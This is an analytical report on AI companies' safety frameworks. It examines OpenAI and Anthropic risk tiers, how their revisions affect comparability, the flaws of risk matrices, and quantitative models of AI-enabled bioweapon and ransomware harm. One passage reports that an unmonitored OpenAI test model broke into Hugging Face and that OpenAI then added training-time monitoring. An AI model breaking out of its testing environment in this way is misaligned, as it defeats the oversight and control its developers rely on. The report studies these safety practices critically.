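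Caputo and colleagues credited the variety of company methods with encouraging innovation, but found that it made the overall risk harder to understand. They therefore recommended more standardisation, with some room for experiment.

Common measurements seem a better place to start than common tiers, because they would make existing scales easier to compare without forcing any company to adopt a bad threshold. For example, each company could use its own framework to rate the same few open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If five companies each rated six models, they would produce 30 ratings, including the cross-company ratings that are now missing. The companies would have to publish their evidence and computing budgets so that readers could distinguish a strict threshold from a weak test.

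Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best private ones, so this exercise would show more about where the High tiers begin than about OpenAI's Critical tier. Comparing the upper tiers would require companies to give the same outside evaluators access to their strongest models under the same conditions.

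## Have the tiers kept their meaning over time?

When a company rewrites its framework, its earlier and later ratings become hard to compare. A High rating for one model in 2025 is comparable to a High rating for the next model in 2026 only if High meant the same thing in both years.

### OpenAI's two editions

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, graded each model before and after safeguards in each of four domains: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about that edition, describes testing at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled. By April 2025, OpenAI had published findings for at least six releases, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.

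The April 2025 edition interrupted that series in several ways. It dropped Low and Medium, so a model below High now has no tier. A reader can convert an old Low or Medium rating to "below High", provided the High threshold has not moved, but cannot tell whether a model now rated below High would have been Low or Medium. For example, when OpenAI placed Astra below High in AI self-improvement, the rating did not indicate whether the model was far from the threshold or just under it.

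The new edition also replaced the grade for risk after safeguards, which had to be Medium or below for release, with a judgement about whether the safeguards are adequate. Both rules can allow the same model to be released. A model graded High before safeguards could be released under the 2023 rule if its grade fell to Medium after them, and can be released now if its safeguards are judged adequate. But the public used to get a grade for the remaining risk, and it didn't get one for Astra.

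OpenAI removed the persuasion domain altogether. In 2024 it had rated GPT-4o Medium overall because of persuasion alone, with the other three domains at Low. Without persuasion, the same model would have been rated Low overall. A related danger, harmful manipulation, appeared in May 2026 in the separate framework that OpenAI wrote for legal purposes.

OpenAI's written thresholds have not changed since April 2025, so its later cyber ratings form a more consistent series. It has since treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High and rated GPT-5.6 Sol High and Astra Critical. But OpenAI has described the High tier in more than one way. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025), the tier includes models that can develop working zero-day exploits for remote attacks, while the framework refers more loosely to automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws.

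### After the August 2026 promise

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised to revise the framework, saying that Astra might have reached the Critical tier and that another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

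OpenAI changed its safeguards first. It now requires automated monitoring when it tests a model or trains one by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), if the model can use tools and is "of Sol capability or higher". OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The trigger is a named model rather than a tier, which could be a steadier reference point than a written description because Sol's abilities can be tested again. But OpenAI did not specify which abilities count, so it is unclear whether the rule covers a model that is better than Sol at hacking but worse at biology.

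In September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. By November, it had introduced the safety cases and reviews described earlier but had not published a third edition of the framework. Its *Safety* news page lists nine posts between 7 October and 9 November, and none is a new edition.

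OpenAI has changed what it must argue before proceeding, but it has not yet changed how it defines its tiers. A safety case contains much more information than a tier label, but it is harder to compare from year to year. For example, two safety cases could both conclude that the risk is acceptable, one by a wide margin and the other only just.

### What "ASL-3" has meant

Anthropic's levels have changed more. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records three uses of the term "AI Safety Level" (ASL).

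| Period | What an AI Safety Level described |
|---|---|
| September 2023 to October 2024 | Both models and sets of safeguards |
| October 2024 to February 2026 | Sets of safeguards, including ones for future models |
| Since February 2026 | Only safeguards already in place |

In March 2025, Anthropic wrote that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels." This is a problem for any framework that uses a single scale of tiers, because a model might be close to automating AI research but far from helping anyone make a weapon, and one level cannot describe both.

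The ASL-3 safeguards changed too. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped prescribing detailed measures and instead set broader standards that its measures had to meet. On 14 May 2025, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic argued that the weapons threat depended on many people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely through a jailbreak than through theft. Eight days after that change, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

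The consequences of reaching a tier also became less certain. Williams and Freund describe an escape clause in the original policy that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the clause to cover cases where a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The 2026 rewrite went further and turned many of the stricter measures into recommendations for the whole industry.

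Anthropic now publishes its main conclusions in Risk Reports every three to six months. These reports discuss whether models have crossed the thresholds, but they also rate overall risk on a separate ordinal scale, with terms such as "very low" and "low". The policy does not define the boundary between those two terms, so when Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, readers had no written definition to check the change against.

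### The automated-research threshold

Anthropic has redefined its threshold for automated AI research more often than any other.

| Version | Date | What a model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | For the lower threshold, fully automate an entry-level researcher's work; for the higher one, dramatically accelerate AI progress |
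| 3.0 | February 2026 | Be able to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | A reworded test, with what Anthropic called "some substantive changes" |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Replace the whole research staff at a competitive cost, or plausibly cause progress to run at double both its expected pace without AI and its fastest past pace |

The last three rows look alike because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) already used a doubling of speed, but versions 3.0 and 3.4 double different baselines. Suppose that AI progress averaged a ninefold gain a year from 2018 to 2024, that its fastest sustained pace was a twelvefold gain a year, and that Anthropic would expect no more than that without AI. Version 3.0, from February, required an 81-fold gain in a year (9 × 9), while version 3.4, from July, requires a 144-fold gain (12 × 12). A 100-fold gain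 would therefore be enough under version 3.0 but not under version 3.4.

The fastest stretch of a period is at least as fast as the period's average, so this change would normally raise the speed requirement or leave it the same. The option of replacing the whole research staff makes the tier easier to reach, but only if models could replace everyone without doubling the pace of progress.

Anthropic also changed how much proof it needs. From October 2024, it had to make a positive case that a model was "sufficiently far" below each threshold, which it could not do for Opus 4. Under version 3.4, Anthropic discusses in a Risk Report whether it *believes* it has crossed a threshold.

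This could change a rating even if the threshold stayed the same. In August 2026, Anthropic concluded that its models had not yet crossed the threshold, although it estimated the acceleration at just under twofold. Williams and Freund report that the higher research threshold in the old policy also amounted to fitting two years of progress into one. With an estimate so close to that, Anthropic could hardly have shown that its models were sufficiently far below the threshold. The comparison is rough because the baselines differ, but the same evidence would probably have led to stricter treatment a year earlier.

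A label can also stay the same while its meaning changes. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.6 below its research threshold in February 2026 and its mid-July models below a much more demanding one in August. The later models could have been well past the threshold Anthropic used for Opus 4.6, but a reader who saw only "below the threshold" both times might conclude that little had changed.

The thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons and for high-stakes misalignment have been steadier, with identical wording in versions 3.0 and 3.4. Anthropic did rename the misalignment threshold.

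### Better definitions or moving goalposts?

Companies may have made these revisions to improve their definitions as they learned more, or to move thresholds that their models were about to cross, because crossing them would be expensive.

The companies may have revised their tiers because they learned more about the risks, since they knew little when they started. OpenAI wrote its first framework well before any model approached the abilities it described. Anthropic set its self-replication threshold partly as a placeholder while it learned more about the threats. The breach at Hugging Face also gave OpenAI a reason to revise its rules that was unrelated to avoiding a tier's requirements, because it exposed dangers during training that the company had not adequately monitored.

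The argument that developers have changed what the tiers mean rests on their incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for rewriting its framework in 2026. Williams and Freund's analysis suggests that an escape clause would not have solved the problem. If Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and then used the clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little to the risk from other developers' models.

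Companies may change their tiers because they have learned more or because they want to avoid the burden of crossing a threshold. Both explanations predict changes when models come close to a threshold, since that is when the burden becomes imminent and when a company finds out whether its definition makes sense. Timing alone therefore cannot settle the question, but the direction of the changes is more informative. A company that was only learning should sometimes make its rules stricter, while one that was avoiding the burden should mostly loosen them.

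| Date | Change | Nearby model | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic stops treating early self-replication as a trigger for ASL-3 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week later | Looser |
| October 2024 | Anthropic requires a case that models are far enough below each threshold | The same | Stricter |
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a month earlier | Stricter |
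| April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion | o3, the same week | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security | Claude Opus 4, eight days later | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops the entry-level researcher threshold | Claude Opus 4.6, the same month | Looser |
| May 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its threshold for new weapons | No clear match | Mixed |
| July 2026 | Anthropic rules out a crossing if progress is steady or slowing | The mid-July models, measured at nearly double speed | Looser |

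The May 2026 change loosened one condition of the threshold and tightened another. In February, the weapon had to threaten damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, but since May comparable damage is enough. The model only had to help significantly in February, and now it has to replace a world-leading specialist. A model that gave an expert team significant help with a weapon far worse than COVID-19, without replacing the specialist, would therefore have crossed only the February threshold, while one that replaced the specialist for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would cross only the May threshold.

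Five of the seven changes with a clear direction were looser, which is weak evidence of a bias toward loosening. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, five or more would have been looser about 23% of the time. The changes also differ in importance, and someone else might have chosen a different list.

Of the individual cases, the February 2026 change fits the goalpost explanation best. Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold within weeks of struggling to rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed it. Under the old policy, crossing it would have required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new policy also dropped that requirement.

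The July change is harder to explain as an attempt to avoid consequences, because by then crossing the threshold could no longer lead to a pause. For example, crossing it would still have required Anthropic to commission a full outside review of any heavily redacted report, and to delay its models if it had a clear lead over competitors. But METR reviewed the research section of the August report anyway. Anthropic's stated reason, that the threshold should mark the start of accelerating progress, is also a good one, though the change may have been convenient.

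OpenAI's rating of Astra is the best evidence against the goalpost explanation. OpenAI promised on 18 August to rewrite the framework, and it could have raised the Critical threshold before finishing its assessment. Instead, it applied the existing wording on 1 September and rated the model Critical. The prospect of that rating had already helped to slow OpenAI's work. The company had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August.

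Learning seems to explain much of the history, though some parts better than others. It is most doubtful as an explanation for Anthropic's research threshold, where the definitions changed most often, the evidence was most subjective and the old consequences of crossing were most severe. Because Anthropic has admitted that it had an incentive, outsiders need more than the company's explanation to judge a revision, although the admission does not show that anyone acted on that incentive.

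### Keeping the ratings comparable

Medical statisticians have dealt with a similar problem. When the United States adopted a new edition of the International Classification of Diseases in 1999, they classified deaths from 1996 under both the old rules and the new ones. Under the new rules, they attributed about 30% fewer of those deaths to influenza and pneumonia. Without this comparison, the drop caused by the change in rules could have been mistaken for medical progress.

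AI companies could do the same whenever they revise a framework, by rating their current models and several older ones under both versions. They have too few models for a useful average, so they should publish each pair of ratings. The results for Anthropic's research threshold might look like this.

| Definition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Models of mid-July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automates an entry-level researcher's work (version 2.2) | Below, according to Anthropic | No published rating; probably hard to rule out |
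| Doubles the pace of progress or replaces the research staff (version 3.4) | No published rating; probably below | Not yet crossed, according to Anthropic; plausibly crossed, according to METR |

The two missing ratings would show how much of the difference between February and August came from the models and how much from the definition.

An old model's tier could also change when it is rated again because testers now have better tools. To separate this from the effect of a new definition, a company could first apply the new definition to the original evidence, then retest the model with current tools. Any change at the first step would be due to the definition. If the tier changed only at the second step, the company had underestimated the model, or users had since found ways to improve its performance.

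Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every model that the company has released to the public and still offers, so a model can be assessed several times. But Anthropic may assess similar models as a group, and the reports stop covering a model once it is retired. Keeping a few retired models in each report, with separate ratings, would let readers compare ratings of the same models over time.

Companies could also track a measurement that does not depend on the tiers. OpenAI reported that scores on its hacking challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. Those scores would remain comparable even if OpenAI rewrote its High threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a company proposal to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other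 tests. Companies could track perplexity on a fixed set of texts for years, but a model that predicts text better is not necessarily more dangerous. Such measurements can show whether models are improving, but they cannot replace a second rating under the old definition.

The simplest protection against companies changing tier definitions to suit their next model would be a delay. A company could apply a stricter definition immediately but adopt a looser one only after rating its next major model under the old wording. If the old definition was flawed, the company could explain why it disagreed with the result, and readers would have both the rating and the objection.

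## What is lost when risk is sorted into a few tiers?

A tier contains less information than the assessment behind it, because it leaves out how far the model is from the next threshold. This would be true even if every company used the same tiers and never revised them. How much it matters depends on how people use the tier.

### What an ordinal scale permits

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation, but its members still disagreed after seven years of debate. The psychologist Stevens (1946) argued in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that they really disagreed about what "measurement" meant. He distinguished four kinds of scale, each of which allows more statistics than the one before.

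| Scale | What it establishes | Example | Statistics it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Whether two things are the same | Football players' numbers | Counts, most common value |
| Ordinal | Which of two things is greater | Hardness of minerals | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Whether two differences are equal | Temperature in Celsius | Mean, standard deviation |
| Ratio | Whether two ratios are equal | Length | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |

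Stevens accepted a statistic only if its result held under every renumbering the scale allows. On an ordinal scale, any numbers in the right order will do, so the tiers "below High", "High" and "Critical" could be numbered 0, 1 and 2 or, just as correctly, 0, 1 and 3. The median model is the same under any such numbering, but which of two groups of models has the higher average can depend on the numbers chosen.

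For example, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. Someone might average these ratings to compare Astra with a model that is High in all three domains.

| Numbers for below High, High and Critical | Astra's average | Average of the model that is High throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 1.67 | 2 |

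Astra comes out equally dangerous, more dangerous or less dangerous, depending on which set of numbers is used. OpenAI's framework gives no reason to prefer one set over another. Adding the ratings instead of averaging them would give the same three results.

The median avoids this problem, but it is High for both models, so it doesn't show Astra's Critical rating. Taking the highest tier is more useful for safety. OpenAI's old overall rating worked this way, which is why a Medium in persuasion alone made GPT-4o Medium overall. But even this method works only if a label means a similar level of risk in every domain. If Medium in persuasion were less dangerous than Low in biology, the overall rating would put models in the wrong order.

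The phrase "risk rose by one level" should mean only that a model crossed one threshold. OpenAI's top cyber rating rose one level with GPT-5.3-Codex and another with Astra, but the two increases in ability may have been very different in size. A model just below a threshold can move up a level after a tiny improvement, while another can improve enormously within a tier without moving up.

### The objection to Stevens's rule

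Many statisticians reject the idea that the type of scale should decide which calculations people may do. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) retells a story by the psychometrician Frederic Lord about a professor who sells numbers for football shirts. First-year students complain that theirs are too low. The numbers are only labels, but a statistician averages them anyway and is able to determine whether chance could explain the first-years' low numbers.

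Louis Guttman, another critic, thought analysts should start with a loss function, which measures how serious each kind of error is, and then choose the calculation that minimizes the loss. John Tukey worried that treating a scale's values as mere ranks wastes good information when its steps are almost equal. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal data often "leads to fruitful results", and that the error depends on how unequal the steps are.

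Some averages of tiers are therefore reasonable. If two evaluators rate the same fifty cases and their average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, that is good evidence that they apply the tiers differently. This conclusion doesn't depend on how far apart High and Critical are.

Averaging Astra's ratings to measure how dangerous it is depends on the distance between tiers. Velleman and Wilkinson recommend checking, after an analysis, whether the conclusion requires a scale that the data could plausibly have. Here it requires equal steps between tiers, and no company has evidence that the steps are equal. Someone could estimate the harm at each tier and average those estimates, but then the estimates would supply the distances and the tier labels would add no information.

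### Likelihood and severity in one grid

Many organisations outside AI assign tiers with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a tier, often shown as green, yellow or red. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare the risks of only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can also put a numerically smaller risk in a higher tier than a larger one.

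*Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains the reason geometrically. If risk is probability multiplied by severity, a 10% chance of 100 deaths is the same risk as a 1% chance of 1,000. On a graph of probability against severity, points of equal risk form a downward-sloping curve. The borders of the matrix's cells are horizontal or vertical, so they can't follow that curve. A finer grid reduces the mismatch but can't remove it.

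Cox then worked out what a matrix could still guarantee. He set three conditions:

- Every risk in the top tier is greater than every risk in the bottom tier.
- A small rise in both likelihood and severity never moves a risk from the bottom tier to the top without passing through a middle one.
- Equal risks get the same tier, as far as a grid allows. Cox enforces this for the top and bottom tiers and tolerates exceptions in between.

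Only one arrangement of three tiers in a three-by-three matrix meets all of these conditions. The top tier has one cell, in the corner for the highest likelihood and severity. The middle tier has three cells, and the bottom tier has the five cells along the edges for the lowest likelihood and lowest severity. Every risk in the lowest likelihood band therefore goes in the bottom tier, even if it would be catastrophic.

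These results assume that risk is probability multiplied by severity, and that each hazard has a single known value for both. In practice both are uncertain. The simplest calculations of ranking errors also assume that hazards are spread evenly over the grid, with no link between probability and severity. But severe events tend to be rarer, which can make a matrix worse than guessing.

Cox showed this with a case in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. Suppose the constant is 0.75 and the matrix divides both scales at 0.5. A hazard with a frequency and severity of 0.375 is in the low tier because it is low on both scales, and its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 and a frequency of 0.15 is in the medium tier because of its severity, but its risk is only 0.09. Every medium hazard in this case has a lower risk than every low one, so ranking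 them at random would be more accurate.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the problem in Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread. The more severe infections were much rarer, as Cox's case requires. Risks in the low tier differed by a factor of 1,000, but every risk the matrix rated medium was still larger than every risk it rated low. The reversal appeared only when the researchers added four invented hazards that fitted the pattern of the real ones. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to make them.

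### A small matrix with large errors

Suppose a risk matrix has one threshold at a probability of 1% and another at 1,000 deaths, and a scenario's tier depends on how many of these thresholds it exceeds. The four scenarios below are invented.

| Scenario | Probability | Deaths | Expected deaths | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin release | 0.9% | 900 | 8.1 | Lowest |
| Attack on a hospital network | 1.1% | 100 | 1.1 | Middle |
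| Engineered pandemic | 0.9% | 10 million | 90,000 | Middle |
| Attack on a dam | 1.1% | 1,100 | 12.1 | Top |

The toxin release ranks below the hospital attack because it just misses both cutoffs, while the hospital attack just passes one. Yet the toxin release has about seven times the expected deaths. The pandemic ranks below the dam attack despite having more than 7,000 times the expected deaths.

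This matrix meets Cox's first condition because every top-tier scenario has at least 10 expected deaths and every lowest-tier scenario has fewer. All the reversals therefore involve the middle tier. That tier includes both the hospital attack and the pandemic, which has about 82,000 times as many expected deaths.

Using these tiers to divide a safety budget could waste most of it. Preventing the hospital attack would avert 1.1 expected deaths, while halving the chance of the pandemic would avert 45,000 but leave its tier unchanged. Cutting the probability of the dam attack from 1.1% to 0.9% would avert only 2.2, but it would look like progress because the scenario would move down a tier.

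People do seem drawn to that kind of progress. The Winton Centre, a University of Cambridge group that studied how people understand risk, found that participants were biased towards moving risks from one colour to another. The bias was strongest among the most numerate. In a study with the public, people who had to pick the worse of two risks from a matrix were right in only 7 of 18 comparisons.

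Basing the tiers on expected deaths, instead of on probability and number of deaths separately, would remove the reversals. If the middle tier started at 1 expected death and the top tier at 10, the toxin release and the hospital attack would share the middle tier, and the pandemic would join the dam attack in the top tier. But the top tier would still cover a very wide range of expected deaths.

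### When the scoring decides the ranking

Many organisations also multiply the ranks on the two sides of the grid. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014), in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, reviewed 30 papers from the oil and gas industry and found that this can make a ranking arbitrary. Most of the papers gave worse categories higher scores, but five gave them lower ones. In one drilling example, the possible outcomes were a severe loss of drilling fluid, a loss of control over the well, and a blowout. The expected losses in the table use the paper's mid-range cost figures.

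| Outcome | Chance | Cost | Score if higher is worse | Score if lower is worse | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid loss | 40% | $3 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) | $1.2 million |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $12.5 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) | $1.25 million |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) | $2.5 million |

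The blowout has the largest expected loss, but it is the last priority under the more common scoring system and the first under the other. Stevens warned about this kind of failure, which happens because the ranks show only an order, but multiplying them treats them as amounts.

Thomas and colleagues also found that changing the width of the categories could change how the outcomes ranked. The top category in their example started at $20 million, so a $20 million loss would have fallen in the same category as a $50 billion one. They found no published study showing that risk matrices improve decisions, though they acknowledged that using one may be better than doing nothing.

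### How much of this applies to AI

Most AI frameworks divide a single scale of capability into tiers instead of using a matrix, so Cox's reversals cannot arise in the same way. Apart from errors near a threshold, a model rated Critical for cyberattacks should be better at them than a model rated High.

The problem of wide tiers also applies to AI safety frameworks. OpenAI's Critical tier, like the oil industry's top category, has no upper limit, so a later model that could break into every major browser in a minute would have the same label as Astra, which took more than a day to break into one.

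Verbal risk ratings lose information too. Thomas and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which people who were told that "very likely" meant a probability above 90% still gave it values from 43% to 99%. Anthropic doesn't define its ratings of "very low" and "low", so readers have even less guidance on how to interpret them.

A company can rank two risks in reverse order when it combines likelihood with severity, as the EU code of practice may lead some to do. Under the code, companies estimate the probability and severity of harm in numbers, words or both, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. They then compare the estimates with their tiers, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A company that rated a risk "unlikely" and "severe" and looked up the tier in a grid could make all of Cox's errors. A company that multiplied numerical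 estimates before sorting the results into tiers would avoid the reversals, though its estimates might still be poor.

Readers can also rank two models' risks in the wrong order by treating a capability tier as a measure of risk. A High model that is open to anyone and has weak filters may be more dangerous than a Critical model on an isolated server.

### When a few tiers are enough

The best argument for tiers is that people usually have only a few ways to respond. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella doesn't need to know whether the chance of rain is 83% or 84%. Weather services issue warnings in a few levels, and they increasingly use risk matrices to choose the level. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, caution that these matrices can produce perverse warnings and that services lack objective ways to check the results. But these are faults in how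 the services assign the levels, and a household with three ways to respond may still need only three levels.

Sorting risk into tiers loses no information that matters for a decision if each boundary between tiers falls exactly where the best response changes. Suppose a company can release a model with ordinary safeguards, release it with strict ones, or hold it back. Let *x* be the expected harm under ordinary safeguards, in millions of dollars.

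| Response | Cost of the response | Harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safeguards | 0 | All of it | *x* |
| Strict safeguards | 40 | 20% | 40 + 0.2*x* |
| Hold the model back | 200 | None | 200 |

Ordinary safeguards have the lowest total when *x* is below 50, strict safeguards when *x* is between 50 and 800, and holding the model back when *x* is above 800. Three tiers with cuts at 50 and 800 would therefore be enough for the company to choose the best response. A model at 700 is more than ten times as dangerous as one at 60, but they would share a tier because strict safeguards are best for both.

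The defence weakens if the cuts are in the wrong places. If the lower cut were at 100, a model at 90 would get ordinary safeguards, for a total of 90 instead of 58. A model at 51 would get them too, but this would raise its total by only 0.8. A misplaced cut therefore does little damage for models near where the cut should be, and much more for misclassified models further away.

### Testing the defence on a safeguard tier

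This defence seems to fit OpenAI's High tier in biology, because that tier triggers definite safeguards. On the same grounds, it makes sense that OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium tiers, because the old rules allowed the release of a model that received either grade after safeguards were applied.

Showing that the High threshold is in the right place is much harder. OpenAI has published no comparison of costs and harms that would justify its position. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) proposes a way to derive such thresholds. A company would first state how much risk is tolerable, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It would then work out how effective its safeguards must be at each level of capability to stay within that limit. A threshold would mark the capability level at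 which weaker safeguards are no longer enough.

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerable level of risk, as they do in aviation, where the American limit is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. AI has no equivalent limit. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum said its members were still working out which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable, and it thought the answer would need public debate. Anthropic later judged its original self-replication threshold too low, which is some evidence that the boundaries between tiers can be misplaced.

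The right place for a cut can also change. If a new jailbreak meant that the strict safeguards in the example stopped only 40% of the harm, the cuts would move from 50 and 800 to 100 and about 267. The company could have released a model at 300 the day before the jailbreak, but now it should not. A threshold defined by capability would stay the same, which is why OpenAI's separate review of safeguards is very important.

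Companies can also respond to risk in more than three ways. OpenAI released Astra with different levels of access for different users. No tier specified those levels, so OpenAI had to rely on the detailed evidence behind the rating to set them. Outsiders therefore lose the most from a coarse label, because they have their own decisions to make, such as how quickly a hospital should update its software, and may know little beyond the label.

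To prepare safeguards in time, a company also needs to know how far a model is from the next threshold. OpenAI worked out its safeguards for the Critical tier only as Astra approached it. If safeguards take six months to build, the best time to start is well before the model reaches the threshold, and the High and Critical tiers do not mark that point. Google's alert thresholds help because they add a point at which the company should start looking more closely.

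By the same reasoning, a tier above Critical would be worth adding only if OpenAI would act differently when a model reached it, such as by refusing to release the model under any safeguards the company had at the time.

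## How would a numerical estimate of AI risk be made?

A numerical estimate gives the amount of harm expected over a stated period, such as the number of deaths next year from attacks that a model makes possible. Other safety-critical industries judge risk by the likelihood and severity of harm, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), whereas AI companies mostly use a model's capabilities as a stand-in for risk.

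### A small example

Suppose an assessor wants to know how many deaths a model would add each year by helping small groups make and release a pathogen. The assessor divides the path to harm into stages and estimates a number for each, with and without the model.

| Stage | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that want to attack | 100 | 100 |
| Share of them that try each year | 2% | 2% |
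| Share of attempts that succeed | 1% | 3% |
| Deaths per success | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 200 | 600 |

The model adds 400 expected deaths a year. This is a long-run average, and most years would have no deaths because, even with the model, a successful attack would happen only about once every 17 years.

Nobody knows these inputs precisely. Suppose the share of groups that try could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%, and the success rate with the model anywhere from 1.5% to 10%.

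| What varies | Added deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Only the share that try | 40 to 4,000 |
| Only the success rate with the model | 100 to 1,800 |
| Both | 10 to 18,000 |

The share of groups that try matters most, because it changes the estimate 100-fold, while the success rate changes it 18-fold. (The success rate itself varies less than sevenfold, but only the part above the 1% that groups achieve unaided counts as the model's effect.) AI companies' tests measure what a model can do and reveal almost nothing about how many groups would use it in an attack. Even if a perfect capability evaluation fixed the success rate at 3%, the estimate could still be anywhere from 40 to 4,000.

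The extremes of 10 and 18,000 occur only if both inputs are at the ends of their ranges at once, which is unlikely. A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by drawing a random value for each input from a distribution, calculating the result, and repeating this thousands of times. Suppose the share that try and the model's addition to the success rate each follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), with 90% of values inside the ranges above. If the two vary independently, 90% of the results fall between about 28 and 6,400. The median is about 420, but the mean is about 1,700 because a few very high results pull it up.

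The calculation can also include safeguards. If filters stop 80% of the groups from getting the model's help, the added loss falls from 400 deaths a year to 80.

### SaferAI's ransomware model

SaferAI, the nonprofit that graded companies' frameworks, has applied this method to cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes its six steps. The assessor chooses scenarios, divides each into stages, estimates the risk without AI, picks tests relevant to each stage, asks experts how a given test result would change the estimate for that stage, and runs a simulation to estimate the total risk.

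Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, then built nine models, for scenarios ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They measured harm in dollars per year. In one scenario, a criminal group of about ten people gets into a small or medium-sized company through a flaw in its internet-facing software, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. These are the inputs without AI:

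| Input | Best estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | – |
| Average ransom per success | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

Multiplying the best estimates gives 128 successful attacks and a loss of about $102 million a year.

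Several of these inputs rest on a series of assumptions. To estimate the number of groups, the team started with about 700 that rent ransomware from larger gangs and assumed that 200 were the right size. It then assumed that 40% of these groups attack companies of this kind, that 40% of those attackers both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the groups that do both get in through software flaws. That leaves about nine groups, which the team rounded to ten.

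The team had three estimates of the number of attempts a year: 150 based on a group's working hours, 350 based on records of successful attacks, and 400 based on the income a group would need to stay motivated. It settled on 200, giving more weight to the working hours. But the two higher estimates assumed that about 10% of attempts succeed, while the rate in the finished model is 6.4%. At that rate, they would have been about 550 and 625, both above the top of the stated range.

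The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of success at each stage of the attack, as listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. For example, the team gave attackers a 70% chance of gaining higher privileges on a machine, 65% of moving to other machines, 90% of collecting valuable data, 90% of keeping contact with their malware and 80% of encrypting the files. Each figure assumes that the attack has reached that stage. Together, these figures give attackers about a 29% chance of passing all five stages, and the other stages reduce it to 6.4%.

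### Adding AI to the model

The team used two benchmarks to represent AI ability: Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. It ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to imagine that a given task was the hardest one an AI model could reliably solve. The experts then estimated what each input to the ransomware model would be if attackers had that AI.

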